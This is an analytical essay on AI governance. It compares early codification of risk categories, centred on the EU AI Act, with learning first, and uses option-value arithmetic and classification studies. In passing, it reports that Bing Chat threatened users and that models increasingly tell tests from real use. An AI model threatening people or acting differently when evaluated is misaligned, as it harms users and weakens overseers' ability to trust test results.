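# Fixing risk categories early or learning first in AI governance

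## What a risk category does, and when it can be fixed

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mostly begin by dividing AI products, uses or models into risk categories, which are classes based on the harm each could cause, and attaching a set of duties to each class. The best-known set is in the European Union's AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, which has four tiers. The first tier is a few practices that the Act bans. The second, called "high-risk", carries heavy duties. In the third, companies that offer chatbots or software for generating images and text must disclose that a machine is involved. The fourth covers everything else, which is most AI software, and carries almost no duties.

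Lawmakers and scholars disagree about when to draw up such categories. Some would codify early, writing the categories into binding rules before there is much evidence about the harms. Others would learn first, gathering evidence through reporting, testing or trials before fixing binding categories.

### From description to fine

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications, compares each CV with the job description and gives the recruiter a list of the top five candidates. The software's risk category depends on its "intended purpose", meaning the use the seller describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The seller checks that purpose against Annex III, a list of uses in the Act. One entry covers recruitment and selection, including systems used "to analyse and filter job applications", as quoted in *Computer Says You're Hired, Fired, Promoted*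 by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The European Commission's *Employment* page, part of its help desk for the Act, gives an almost identical ranking tool as a worked example. The Commission treats that tool as high-risk even though recruiters can overrule it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision.

The rules in the European Commission's *Article 6* exempt a listed system from the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four things: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has already finished, checking past decisions for patterns, or doing preparatory work for someone else's assessment. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. In EU law, profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate people, which a tool that ranks candidates does almost by definition.

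Article 16, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, therefore requires the seller to put the software through a conformity assessment (a procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements), affix the CE mark and register the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the employer must put competent people with real authority in charge of oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the authorities.

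A company that ignores these duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under the penalty article in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For a firm with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small firms, the lower figure is the maximum, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million risks at most €150,000. These duties do not bind anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU regulation of July 2026 that amended the Act, moved their start date for recruitment tools from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

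If legislators had left recruitment out of Annex III, the ranking tool would be subject to at most the transparency duties that the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes for chatbots and deep fakes. Since it neither talks to applicants nor generates content for them, it would probably be subject to none. The assessment, registration, logs and notice to applicants would not be required, and a rejected candidate would have to rely on data protection and discrimination law. Breaches of the transparency duties carry the same maximum fine as breaches of the high-risk duties, €15 million or 3%, so the category mainly determines how much work a company must do before and after it sells the product.

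The European Commission exempts software that organises CVs into a searchable database from the high-risk category, but the same software becomes high-risk if its maker adds a "best match" score.

### Three ways to sort

The recruitment entry sorts by use. The same ranking technique, applied to films, would fall outside it.

The AI Act also categorizes AI by product. AI is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain older EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. This can include AI that operates robots, drones or medical devices. The category therefore depends on those other laws. If EU legislators decided that some kind of device no longer needed outside assessment, the AI in it would immediately leave the high-risk tier, without any change to the AI Act.

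The remaining way is to sort by what a model can do. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, so it has no single intended use to look up in a list. The Act places such a model in a category called "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". Capabilities are hard to measure, so legislators added a proxy. Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), regulators presume that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. This kind of cut-off is called a compute threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, then test the model adversarially, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Several AI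 companies also sort by capability in their own policies, promising stricter safeguards once a model can, for example, give substantial help in making a biological weapon.

One piece of software can fall under more than one of these categories. If the CV-ranking company builds its tool on a very large general-purpose model, the model's developer has duties because of what the model can do, and the company has duties because of what it sells the tool for. Countries favour different ways of sorting. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a comparison of five early sets of rules, found that China and the United States targeted the technology, while the EU, Canada and Brazil combined technology with application.

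### Rules, standards and where they stand

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles in advance what the law requires. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", leaves that to be settled when a case arises. Risk categories look like pure rules, and some come close. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the Annex III list as exhaustive. They also draw the kind of sharp line that rules produce. Software that scores a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but software that scores a company's is not, even when it also assesses the owner backing the company's loan.

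In practice, rules and standards are combined. The recruitment entry is a rule. The exemption for systems without "significant risk" is a standard, limited by a rule that no system that profiles people can be exempted. For general-purpose models, the standard comes first. That standard is "high impact capabilities", the 10^25 FLOP threshold is a rule used as a proxy for it, and a developer above the threshold may still argue that its model is an exception. Asking whether a law fixes its categories early is therefore a little too coarse, because a legislature can fix the list and leave the exemption open, or do the opposite.

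Where a category is written down also matters, because each place has its own procedure for changing it, and some of these procedures are usually harder than others.

| Where the category stands | Who can change it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | The legislature, by passing a new law | The AI Act's list of banned practices |
| Annex to a statute | An executive body, within limits set by the statute | The uses in Annex III |
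| Agency or executive order | An agency or a head of government | The Commission's designation of one model as a systemic risk |
| Official guidance | The agency that issued it | The Commission's worked examples on recruitment |
| Company policy | The company | A developer's own capability thresholds |

The Commission can amend Annex III through a delegated act, which lets it change non-essential parts of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. The instruments further down the table are easier to change, and the categories they set are less dependable. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report the computing power they used in training, but Donald Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. Guidance is weaker still. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026)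 are expressly non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, so a company that followed the guidance in good faith could still lose in court.

The ordering is only a rough guide to speed. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish its guidelines on the high-risk tier, but the draft came out in May.

### The two positions

The case for writing risk categories into law early is strongest where harm is hard to see. A rejected job applicant does not know that a program ranked her forty-first, so she does not complain, and a government that waits for evidence may be waiting for data nobody is collecting. A binding category addresses this by requiring employers to keep logs and notify applicants. Companies also learn what they must build while their designs are still easy to change, and legislators can act before the firms with the most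 to lose are large enough to fight the rules entry by entry.

Those who would learn first reply that setting a risk category without evidence means fining companies on the basis of a guess. Their standard example is the AI Act, because the Commission acknowledged when it proposed the law in 2021 that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. They argue that a bad guess imposes costs on harmless products and leaves harmful ones unregulated, and that it soon gains defenders, including the consultants and certifiers whose business depends on it. Meanwhile, a government can require companies to report incidents without first deciding which systems are dangerous, and it can let courts apply existing negligence and discrimination law.

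*Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), by Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, offers some support to both sides. Kaminski argues that treating harms as risks is itself a choice with consequences. This approach tends to assume that people will use the technology, deals poorly with harms that are hard to count, and can present policy decisions as technical ones. She also finds that the light form of risk regulation now common for AI lacks the feedback of tort liability, in which injured people bring cases and courts respond. That helps the case for learning first. But she also warns that attempts to make risk regulation more responsive are open to capture by the industries being regulated. A government that leaves its categories open for years while it learns is exposed to the same risk.

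Most governments fall somewhere between fixing risk categories early and learning first. The AI Act is near the early end, though it has exemptions and can be revised. Britain's 2023 "pro-innovation approach", which *Comparing Apples to Oranges* cites as having no binding requirements, is near the other end.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say how it should develop. By the time the effects are plain, factories, habits and livelihoods depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission from the first decade of the twentieth century, which considered dust from untarred roads the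 most serious problem caused by the motor car.

People cite the Collingridge dilemma both for acting early and for waiting, but it does not settle which is better. Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting. He advised decision-makers to expect to be wrong and to prefer options they could correct easily. This advice applies to risk categories as well as to technology, because laws can also become difficult to change. Lock-in occurs when a category persists after evidence has shown it to be wrong, because changing it is expensive, slow or opposed. Waiting does not by itself produce knowledge either. If employers used software to rank CVs for ten years without logging or disclosing it, a government would know about as little as it did at the start, and far more employers would depend on the software.

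### Wrong place or wrong lines

Evidence can show that a set of categories is wrong in two ways, which people often confuse when arguing about timing. An item can be in the wrong category, or the categories can divide the field along the wrong lines, in which case moving items between them will not help.

When the AI Act was adopted in 2024, its list of banned practices wrongly left out "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. After the apps had spread, legislators added them to the list through the Digital Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). This moved one item without changing the tiers themselves. The same regulation also addressed a definition that could include too much. Its drafters judged that the old definition of "safety component" risked covering more AI than the danger justified,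 and they made clear that software meant solely for convenience or better performance does not count.

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by use and by product, which proved to be the wrong way to classify general-purpose models. A model that drafts letters, writes code and ranks CVs has no single place in such a scheme, and a new entry in Annex III would not have given it one. Before adopting the Act, legislators had to add a separate chapter that sorted these models by capability. The dust commission is a useful comparison. If Britain had classed cars by the dust they raised, officials might have classified every car correctly and still missed collisions and exhaust fumes.

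Suppose researchers found that ranking tools hurt applicants badly where recruiters accept the ranking unread, and hardly at all where recruiters check it. The European Commission holds that human involvement cannot change whether a system's purpose falls within Annex III, so keeping recruitment on that list would burden careful employers, while removing it would free careless ones. The Commission may add conditions to the exemption by delegated act if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that the systems concerned pose no significant risk. But a new condition would not exempt the ranking tool even where recruiters check its output, because the Act treats a listed system that profiles people as high-risk whatever conditions it meets. The Commission's power to add conditions does not let it change the profiling rule, so removing that rule would take a new statute.

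Putting a category in the wrong tier is also easier to notice than drawing its boundaries wrongly. Regulators see incidents accumulate in a lightly regulated tier, or find no problems in years of logs from a heavily regulated one. Wrong boundaries can stay hidden for longer because regulators collect data by category. If the logs record every ranking but not whether a recruiter read past the first name on the list, regulators never reach the finding about careless employers. A government that learns first has the same problem, because it must also decide what data to collect before it starts.

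## When waiting for evidence is worth its cost

Economists studying the preservation of wild land worked out half a century ago when a decision is worth delaying. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied irreversible development, such as a dam that floods a valley. If a government will know more later about what the valley is worth, leaving it alone for now has an extra value, because the government can still choose when the information arrives. Economists call this "option value", or sometimes "quasi-option value". The French economist Claude Henry published the same idea in the same year.

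### What an open choice is worth

In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) reduced the argument to a choice over two periods. Suppose a government can build the dam now or decide later. In the second period, the dam will be worth 60, and the valley will be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability. The government will learn the valley's value at the start of that period.

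If the government compares only averages, it builds the dam, because the dam is worth 60 and the valley 50. If it waits, half the time it learns that the valley is worth 100 and keeps it, and half the time it learns that the valley is worthless and builds the dam, which is still worth 60. Waiting therefore yields 80 on average, compared with 60 for building at once. The difference of 20 is the option value, so building at once makes sense only if an early dam would earn at least 20 more in the first period than the valley would.

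Let D be the dam's worth in the second period and V the valley's. Option value is E[max(D, V)] − max(E[D], E[V]), where E is the average over all possible outcomes. It is never negative, because a government that looks first can always ignore what it learns, and it does not depend on a dislike of risk. Fisher showed that a company's option to postpone building a factory until it knows the price of its product has the same mathematical form.

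According to the OECD, the option value argument for delay requires uncertainty, an irreversible action and an opportunity to learn more. People who make this argument tend to forget the third condition. Without an opportunity to learn, Fisher wrote, "nothing would be gained by postponing a decision".

A law that fixes a risk category resembles the dam to the extent that legislators cannot easily reverse it. *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, by the American legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025), argues that laws are usually hard to reverse because companies reorganise their business around them, and the resulting inertia preserves even badly designed ones. It concludes that lawmakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long.

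But leaving a product unregulated can also have permanent effects. An applicant who loses several years of her career because a program kept ranking her last does not get those years back when the law improves. Where the harm is permanent and the law is easy to change, regulating early keeps more choices open than waiting does, so the theory of option value supports it.

Legislators can also choose how much to regulate, for instance by imposing light duties first. Arrow and Fisher's result is simplest for all-or-nothing decisions, and economists have debated how far it extends to decisions of degree. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the result holds more widely than economists generally recognise, though it can fail under some assumptions about how people trade off present benefits against future ones.

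### A two-period model of a risk category

The same reasoning, applied to risk categories, needs only a little arithmetic. Take a legislature deciding how to classify software that ranks job applicants, and divide the future into two periods of a few years each. The legislature can codify early, picking a category now on little evidence, or wait and pick one at the start of the second period. Six quantities decide which is cheaper:

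- H is the harm to applicants in each period without a correct category.
- C is what companies spend on compliance in each period with a category in force, right or wrong.
- K is the one-off cost of revising a category.
- q is the chance that an early category is right.
- s is the chance that a category is right if the legislature waits before choosing it.
- r is the chance that legislators correct a wrong early category before the second period.

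To keep the sums short, assume that a right category removes the harm entirely and a wrong one removes none of it.

If the legislature codifies early, companies pay C in both periods. With chance 1 − q the category is wrong, and applicants suffer H in the first period. By the second period legislators have either corrected the mistake, at a cost of K, or left it in place, in which case applicants suffer H again. The expected loss is:

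2C + (1 − q)[H(2 − r) + rK]

If the legislature waits, companies pay nothing in the first period but applicants suffer H in full. In the second period companies pay C, and with chance 1 − s the category is wrong anyway and applicants suffer H once more. The expected loss is:

C + H(2 − s)

If H = 100, C = 20, K = 30, q = 0.4 and s = 0.9, waiting costs 130 and codifying early costs 160 − 42r. These numbers illustrate how the parts interact and are not estimates for hiring software. Codifying early costs 122.2 if legislators correct nine mistakes in ten (r = 0.9) and 155.8 if they correct one in ten (r = 0.1). It costs less than waiting when r is above about 0.71.

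A legislature that expects to guess wrong six times out of ten should still codify early if it will correct at least seven in ten of its mistakes, because an early category costs companies only 20 in the first period and has a 40% chance of sparing applicants a harm of 100.

| Assumptions | Codifying early | Waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistakes are easy to correct (r = 0.9) and waiting is informative (s = 0.9) | 122.2 | 130 |
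| Mistakes are hard to correct (r = 0.1) and waiting is informative | 155.8 | 130 |
| Mistakes are easy to correct and waiting teaches nothing (s = 0.4) | 122.2 | 180 |
| Mistakes are hard to correct and waiting teaches nothing | 155.8 | 180 |
| As in the top row, but legislators weaken a right category half the time | 142.2 | 130 |
| As in the second row, but first-period harm is permanent | 215.8 | 230 |

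If waiting teaches nothing, the legislature's chance of being right stays at 0.4. Waiting then costs 180, more than codifying early, whether mistakes are easy or hard to correct. Legislators who learn nothing might not discover their early mistakes either, which would put r near zero, but codifying early would still cost less, at 160. When nobody learns or corrects anything, an early guess is worth making if qH, the harm it can be expected to prevent in the first period, exceeds C, the cost of complying with it. Here qH is 40 and C is 20. If C were 50, the legislature would do better to wait, even though its guess would never improve.

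When mistakes are hard to correct, waiting is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of choosing the right category from 0.4 to about 0.64, which a few good studies might achieve. When mistakes are easy to correct, the chance has to rise to about 0.98, and very little research on a social problem is that conclusive.

An early category that is right can also be weakened later. Suppose that half the time, companies persuade legislators to weaken a right category in the second period, and the harm returns. This adds 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20 to the cost of codifying, bringing it to 142.2 even where mistakes are easy to correct. Waiting now has the lower cost at every value of r, because codifying would still have a cost of 138 with perfect correction. The comparison is a little unfair to early codification, because companies could also weaken a category adopted after waiting, but they would do so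 in a third period, which the model does not include.

The model's most serious omission is irreversible harm, since it assumes that harm stops as soon as a correct category takes effect. Suppose instead that everyone harmed in the first period suffers just as much in the second. Waiting then adds another 100 to total harm for certain, while codifying early adds 60 on average, because the category has a 40% chance of preventing the first-period harm. When mistakes are hard to correct, the totals become 230 for waiting and 215.8 for codifying early, so codifying early is better in the case where waiting had looked best. A harm large enough to end a company or kill many people would dominate the calculation, and its probability is usually what legislators know least about.

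The model also keeps harm constant over time. If use of the software triples between the periods and compliance costs do not change, waiting costs 150, while codifying early costs 134.2 if correction is easy and 263.8 if it is hard. Fast growth increases the loss from being stuck with a wrong category in the second period. But growth alone does not favour waiting, because a legislature that corrects its mistakes still does better by starting early. The model leaves out the benefits people lose when a wrong category keeps a useful product off the market, and including them would count against early codification.

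### Whether evidence arrives by itself

The model treats s as fixed, but a legislature can influence it. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whatever the government decides about development. This assumption is reasonable for a valley, which botanists can survey while the government waits, but much less so for AI, because most of the relevant evidence starts out inside the companies that a risk category would regulate.

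*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described early measures as potentially "ineffective or unnecessary". The 2026 edition adds that they could be harmful and could become entrenched, which covers the problem that r represents in the model. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, including an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It does not recommend any particular policy.

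Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why evidence on AI comes slowly. Tests before release are poor predictors of how models behave after release. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable models, so a regulator relying on those tests would have missed the change. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use. For a harm that arises in use, such as a recruiter trusting a bad ranking, years of laboratory work might barely raise s.

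Developers also know things that outsiders do not, such as a model's training data, the safety problems that came up during its development and its results on internal tests. Independent researchers cannot easily reproduce the work because the cost of training the leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

Evidence can also go out of date. The best systems improve from month to month, while major legislation takes years. A careful study may describe models that people no longer use, as happened with a trial of biological risk at the AI company Anthropic. A legislature that waits for such a study may get reliable findings that don't apply to current models.

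These obstacles are worse for some harms than for others. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for software vulnerabilities, while researchers still rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory to assess risks from future capabilities. Waiting did produce evidence about the "nudification" apps that the EU banned in 2026. Their harm became obvious once the apps spread, but by then many people had already suffered it.

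Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that a United Nations panel reached much the same view in July 2026, warning that clear evidence may come too late to be useful. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

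*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) makes a short case for learning first. Seventeen researchers published it in September 2024, during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced AI models. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They argued that passing significant legislation without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good.

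They wanted researchers to gather evidence on marginal risk, the risk that an AI model adds beyond what existing technology such as a search engine already makes possible. If a library book contains the same poison recipe that a model would give, a rule aimed at the model will prevent little. They also observed that the EU and the United States had set compute thresholds with "no solid evidence" to support them. To avoid waiting indefinitely, they proposed a blueprint that would match possible findings to policy responses in advance, so that people who disagree about what AI will be able to do could still agree on how to respond to each finding.

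In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating can prevent that evidence from appearing. They compare such demands to the tobacco industry's long campaign for more research, and warn that industries facing regulation have an interest in emphasising doubt. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but an argument that benefits an industry can still be correct. Their claims about how evidence on AI is produced are more persuasive.

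One example from Casper and colleagues is Bing Chat, which Microsoft released in February 2023 and which sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but didn't publish a report on their causes, so other developers and regulators learned little from the episode. Casper and colleagues also note that researchers study what they can easily measure. Developers can train a language model to stop making openly prejudiced statements, but subtler associations between groups of people and qualities remain. For a tool that ranks candidates, those associations are probably the greater danger, because it can rank someone low without writing anything offensive. A record without accidents may only mean that the accident has not happened yet, as with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.

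Their remedy depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. They argue that thin evidence can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 process measures, including registering the most advanced models with a government, having outsiders assess them, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

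Seen this way, the two groups disagree about much less. Bommasani and colleagues asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policy. They too favoured transparency requirements, suggested a registry of capable models and wanted a system for reporting harms. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify delaying restrictions, but they object that the statement rarely specified what governments should make companies do, and that its milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, were so vague that existing work had arguably met some of them.

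In the model, raising s from 0.4 to 0.9 cuts the cost of waiting from 180 to 130, so a reporting duty that achieved this would be worth having at any cost below 50. That limit is two and a half times what companies would pay in one period to comply with the full category. However, a reporting duty might raise s by much less.

Dickinson and Frazier doubt that paperwork teaches governments much. If a government requires audits and disclosures without paying for people who can evaluate them, they argue, it gets only the appearance of oversight. Their example is the environmental impact statement that American law requires for many projects, which may cost between $250,000 and $2 million on average, though little information exists on whether the analyses are worth the money. Casper and colleagues, who list 15 measures, consider the downside of registering models above a cost or compute threshold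 to be "practically negligible". That is believable for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, and several large developers have already promised to do much of what is on the list. The 15 measures could be a heavy burden for a small firm selling a CV-ranking tool.

Dickinson and Frazier would rather rely on the courts. Judges already know how to assess whether a product was defective or a company negligent, and lawsuits bring out facts about failures that no legislature could have foreseen. This is a serious proposal for learning without fixed risk categories, but it works only if injured people know they have a claim, which the victim of a car crash does but a rejected applicant often does not.

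Lawsuits can also discourage companies from collecting evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that opposing lawyers can use internal documents, such as an engineer's email about a design flaw, to win over a jury. A company that follows this advice writes less down, which leaves less evidence for later court cases. A duty to document risks removes that choice, so we would probably learn more from lawsuits if some process regulation came first.

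The AI Act's high-risk tier combines process duties, such as keeping logs and registering a system, with a requirement closer to a substantive restriction, passing a conformity assessment before sale. A legislature could therefore require logs early, for a roughly defined class of products, and delay the assessment until regulators could tell from the logs which products needed it. It would still have to define the class, but a mistake would leave some companies keeping unnecessary records rather than shut them out of the market. Researchers seem to be moving towards this position. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers from around the world agree, says that policymakers could greatly help research by establishing "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for the developers of the most advanced models.

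### Britain's approach since 2023

Britain is the best-known example of a government that chose to wait. Its 2023 white paper set out five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, and left regulators to apply them in their own sectors under existing laws. A British company that sells CV-ranking software therefore has no AI risk category to check, but it must comply with data protection and equality law, as it would for any other software.

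Gikay (2024), in *Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK's incrementalism*, defends the UK's incremental approach. He argues that the AI Act's fixed categories regulate some harmless systems too heavily and some harmful ones too lightly, and he would have Britain adopt a general principle for judging risk in context instead of a list. He also divides the regulator's task into judging how severe a harm could be, classifying it, and finding out how often it happens. He considers the last of these particularly important for AI. A use that looks dangerous in theory may rarely hurt anyone, because of how an organisation works or because of technical limits.

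Waiting for evidence should help most with learning how often harm happens, but Britain, which waited, had created fewer legal means of collecting that evidence than the EU, which codified early. In February 2025 Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions against their 15 measures. Britain had one, its AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. Britain did not require developers to register models, report incidents or monitor how people used their systems after release. The EU had nine of the measures in full and five in part. Most of the EU's duties did not yet apply, and the scorers favour this kind of law, but the difference between the two is large.

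Britain did gain expertise about the models themselves. In early 2025 the institute was building its capacity to evaluate their risks, and a year later its staff served as part of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*. That expertise is useful for judging whether a model could help someone attack a computer network, but of little use for finding out how many employers use ranking tools or how often those tools wrongly reject people. British regulators can investigate such questions under their existing powers, but investigating one firm at a time does not produce the kind of record that a general reporting duty would.

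In the model's terms, Britain protected itself against a low r because it had no AI statute to repeal, but it did much less to raise s. For hiring software, the cost of waiting could therefore be nearer 180 than 130.

Britain could still learn from the EU's AI Act. If European employers keep logs under the Act and researchers can study them, British legislators will get evidence without imposing the logging duty themselves. This is close to the independent learning that Arrow and Fisher assumed. The comparison between Britain and the EU will be imperfect, because British companies that sell AI systems in the EU must follow the Act there and may build the same product for both markets. The comparison has also barely begun, because the EU's duties for recruitment tools do not apply until December 2027.

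## How much certainty a fixed category gives

The two-period model did not count predictability as a benefit of early codification, though supporters of early codification often name it first. The value of predictability depends on how many companies need to know their category in advance and whether they can determine it from the written law.

### Who works out the answer, and when

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the standard analysis, Harvard economist and law professor Louis Kaplow treated the choice between a rule and a standard as a choice about who works out what the law requires, and when. If legislators leave that work to a judge, every company has to predict the judge's decision until the judge makes it.

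Rules take more work to write than standards, because legislators must study the problem in detail, including cases that may never come up. They take less work to apply, because a company can read what the rule requires and a court need only check whether the company followed it. A standard such as "reasonable care" takes almost no work to write, but each company that wants to obey it pays lawyers to predict how a court would apply it, and courts have to work out what it requires in each dispute. Legislators write a rule only once, so it takes less work overall than a standard when the same question arises often.

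If F is the extra cost of writing the rule, a the saving each time someone applies it and n the number of times, the rule pays when n × a is greater than F. Suppose legislators spend €2 million working out which hiring tools are dangerous. A company then pays a lawyer €2,000 to check the list, where predicting a court's view would have cost €20,000. The saving is €18,000 per product, and the rule has paid for itself by the 112th product. (The figures are invented.)

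The price of an answer also affects how companies behave. Many companies will pay €2,000, but few small ones will pay €20,000. Those that don't pay have to guess, and a court ruling years later comes too late for the applicants they have already rejected. For this reason, Kaplow expected conduct to follow the content of rules more closely than the content of standards.

Critics of rules usually object that they are crude. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, written with support from the technology industry association CCIA Europe, Ebers (2024) says the AI Act regulates some areas too heavily and others too lightly because it uses a closed list of categories and doesn't classify systems case by case. Kaplow argued that this kind of objection confuses how detailed a law is with when someone decides its content, since legislators can write a rule with twenty exceptions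 and a judge can apply a standard very simply. More detailed rules could fix some of what Ebers dislikes, but they would take more work to write and read.

Kaplow's argument favours a written category for AI uses that are common and alike. Thousands of employers use similar software to rank job applicants, and the makers of that software all need the same legal question answered. The argument favours a standard for rare uses, such as one industrial company's software that detects passengers fighting in live camera footage from trains. Few firms will ever build such software, so debating a category for it would be a poor use of a legislature's time.

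It is harder to judge whether a fixed rule is worth its cost for new uses. A new kind of product may become common, which would make n large, but legislators who understand it poorly must spend more to write a good rule, and the rule may soon need replacing. Only questions that arise before the rule goes out of date count towards n. If the law on hiring tools changes after the 60th product, the rule will have saved €1.08 million and cost €2 million.

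### Sorting real software

All of this assumes that companies can tell from the list which category their systems fall into. The German initiative appliedAI, which promotes AI in business, tested this assumption while the AI Act was still a draft. For *AI Act* (2023), its staff assessed 106 AI systems from a public library of examples, covering ten business functions. They asked whether each system counted as AI under the draft, whether it fell within the law's scope, whether the draft banned it and, if not, whether it was high-risk.

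Researchers who sorted 106 AI systems into risk tiers put 19 (18%) in the high-risk tier and 44 (42%) in the low-risk tier. They thought one system, which used face recognition at an airport, might be banned, and they could not classify the remaining 42 (40%). The true high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, while the Commission had expected 5% to 15%.

| Business function | High-risk | Unclear | Low-risk |
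| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human resources | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Marketing and sales | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| Accounting and finance | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Production and manufacturing | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Legal | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| All ten functions | 19 | 42 | 44 |

The amount of doubt varied widely by business function. In human resources, where the draft explicitly named recruitment, appliedAI could classify nine out of ten systems. Marketing systems were even easier to classify, because the list hardly covers marketing. In accounting and finance, the staff were unsure about seven out of ten.

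Most of the trouble came from a few terms. It was unclear whether "safety component" covered software that checks trackside photographs of passing freight wagons for damage. The software is not part of the train, but there could be an accident if it misses a fault. The draft also covered software that allocates a "task" to workers, and a route suggested to a lorry driver might be a task or merely advice. appliedAI thought this depended on what the employer expected and whether ignoring the suggestion would hurt the driver. Its staff also could not tell whether a bank that screens payments for money laundering, as the law requires, does so "on behalf of" the police. Each of these terms is a small standard inside a rule, so people still have to predict how it will be applied, which the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

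One sentence in the legal text can remove such a doubt. appliedAI classed software that detects cyber-attacks on an energy organisation as high-risk under the Commission's text. It added that the software would not be high-risk under a later draft from the EU's member states, which stated that components used only for cybersecurity are not safety components.

The 40% figure probably overstates the problem. Some descriptions in the library had too little detail to classify, and a company would know more about its own product. EU officials told appliedAI that most of the unclear cases could turn out to be low-risk. appliedAI also had its own view of the regulation, which it called a systemic disadvantage for European industry in the study's foreword. The study left open whether different people would classify the same system the same way.

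Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise exactly, but two later studies used the Act as adopted. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) gave 78 employees of a very large industrial company an online questionnaire that led them through the Act's categories. Eleven worked under observation, and half of the ten who later gave feedback felt confident using the questionnaire on their own. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported trouble with particular questions, and nine of those cited the question about whether other EU product laws required an outside assessment. The term "safety component" again caused confusion, partly because the EU's machinery law defines it differently. The researchers measured difficulty and confidence rather than accuracy, so the 46 who reported no trouble may still have chosen the wrong category.

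The second study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, came from appliedAI's sister institute, the appliedAI Institute for Europe. Researchers used a language model, followed by human legal review, to sort 2,451 AI uses from 628 German start-ups into risk categories. They gave each start-up the category of its riskiest use but could not place 69 start-ups (11%). Of the other 559, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had only transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk.

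The two studies' figures for doubt, 40% and 11%, can't be compared directly because the earlier study counted systems and the later one counted companies. In the later count, one clearly high-risk product can settle a start-up's category even if its other products are hard to classify. The researchers also ignored the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk, so their high-risk share may be too high. The doubt has the same source in both studies. The institute notes that software that plans shifts from expected customer numbers may be low-risk, but can easily become high-risk if it uses the characteristics of individual employees.

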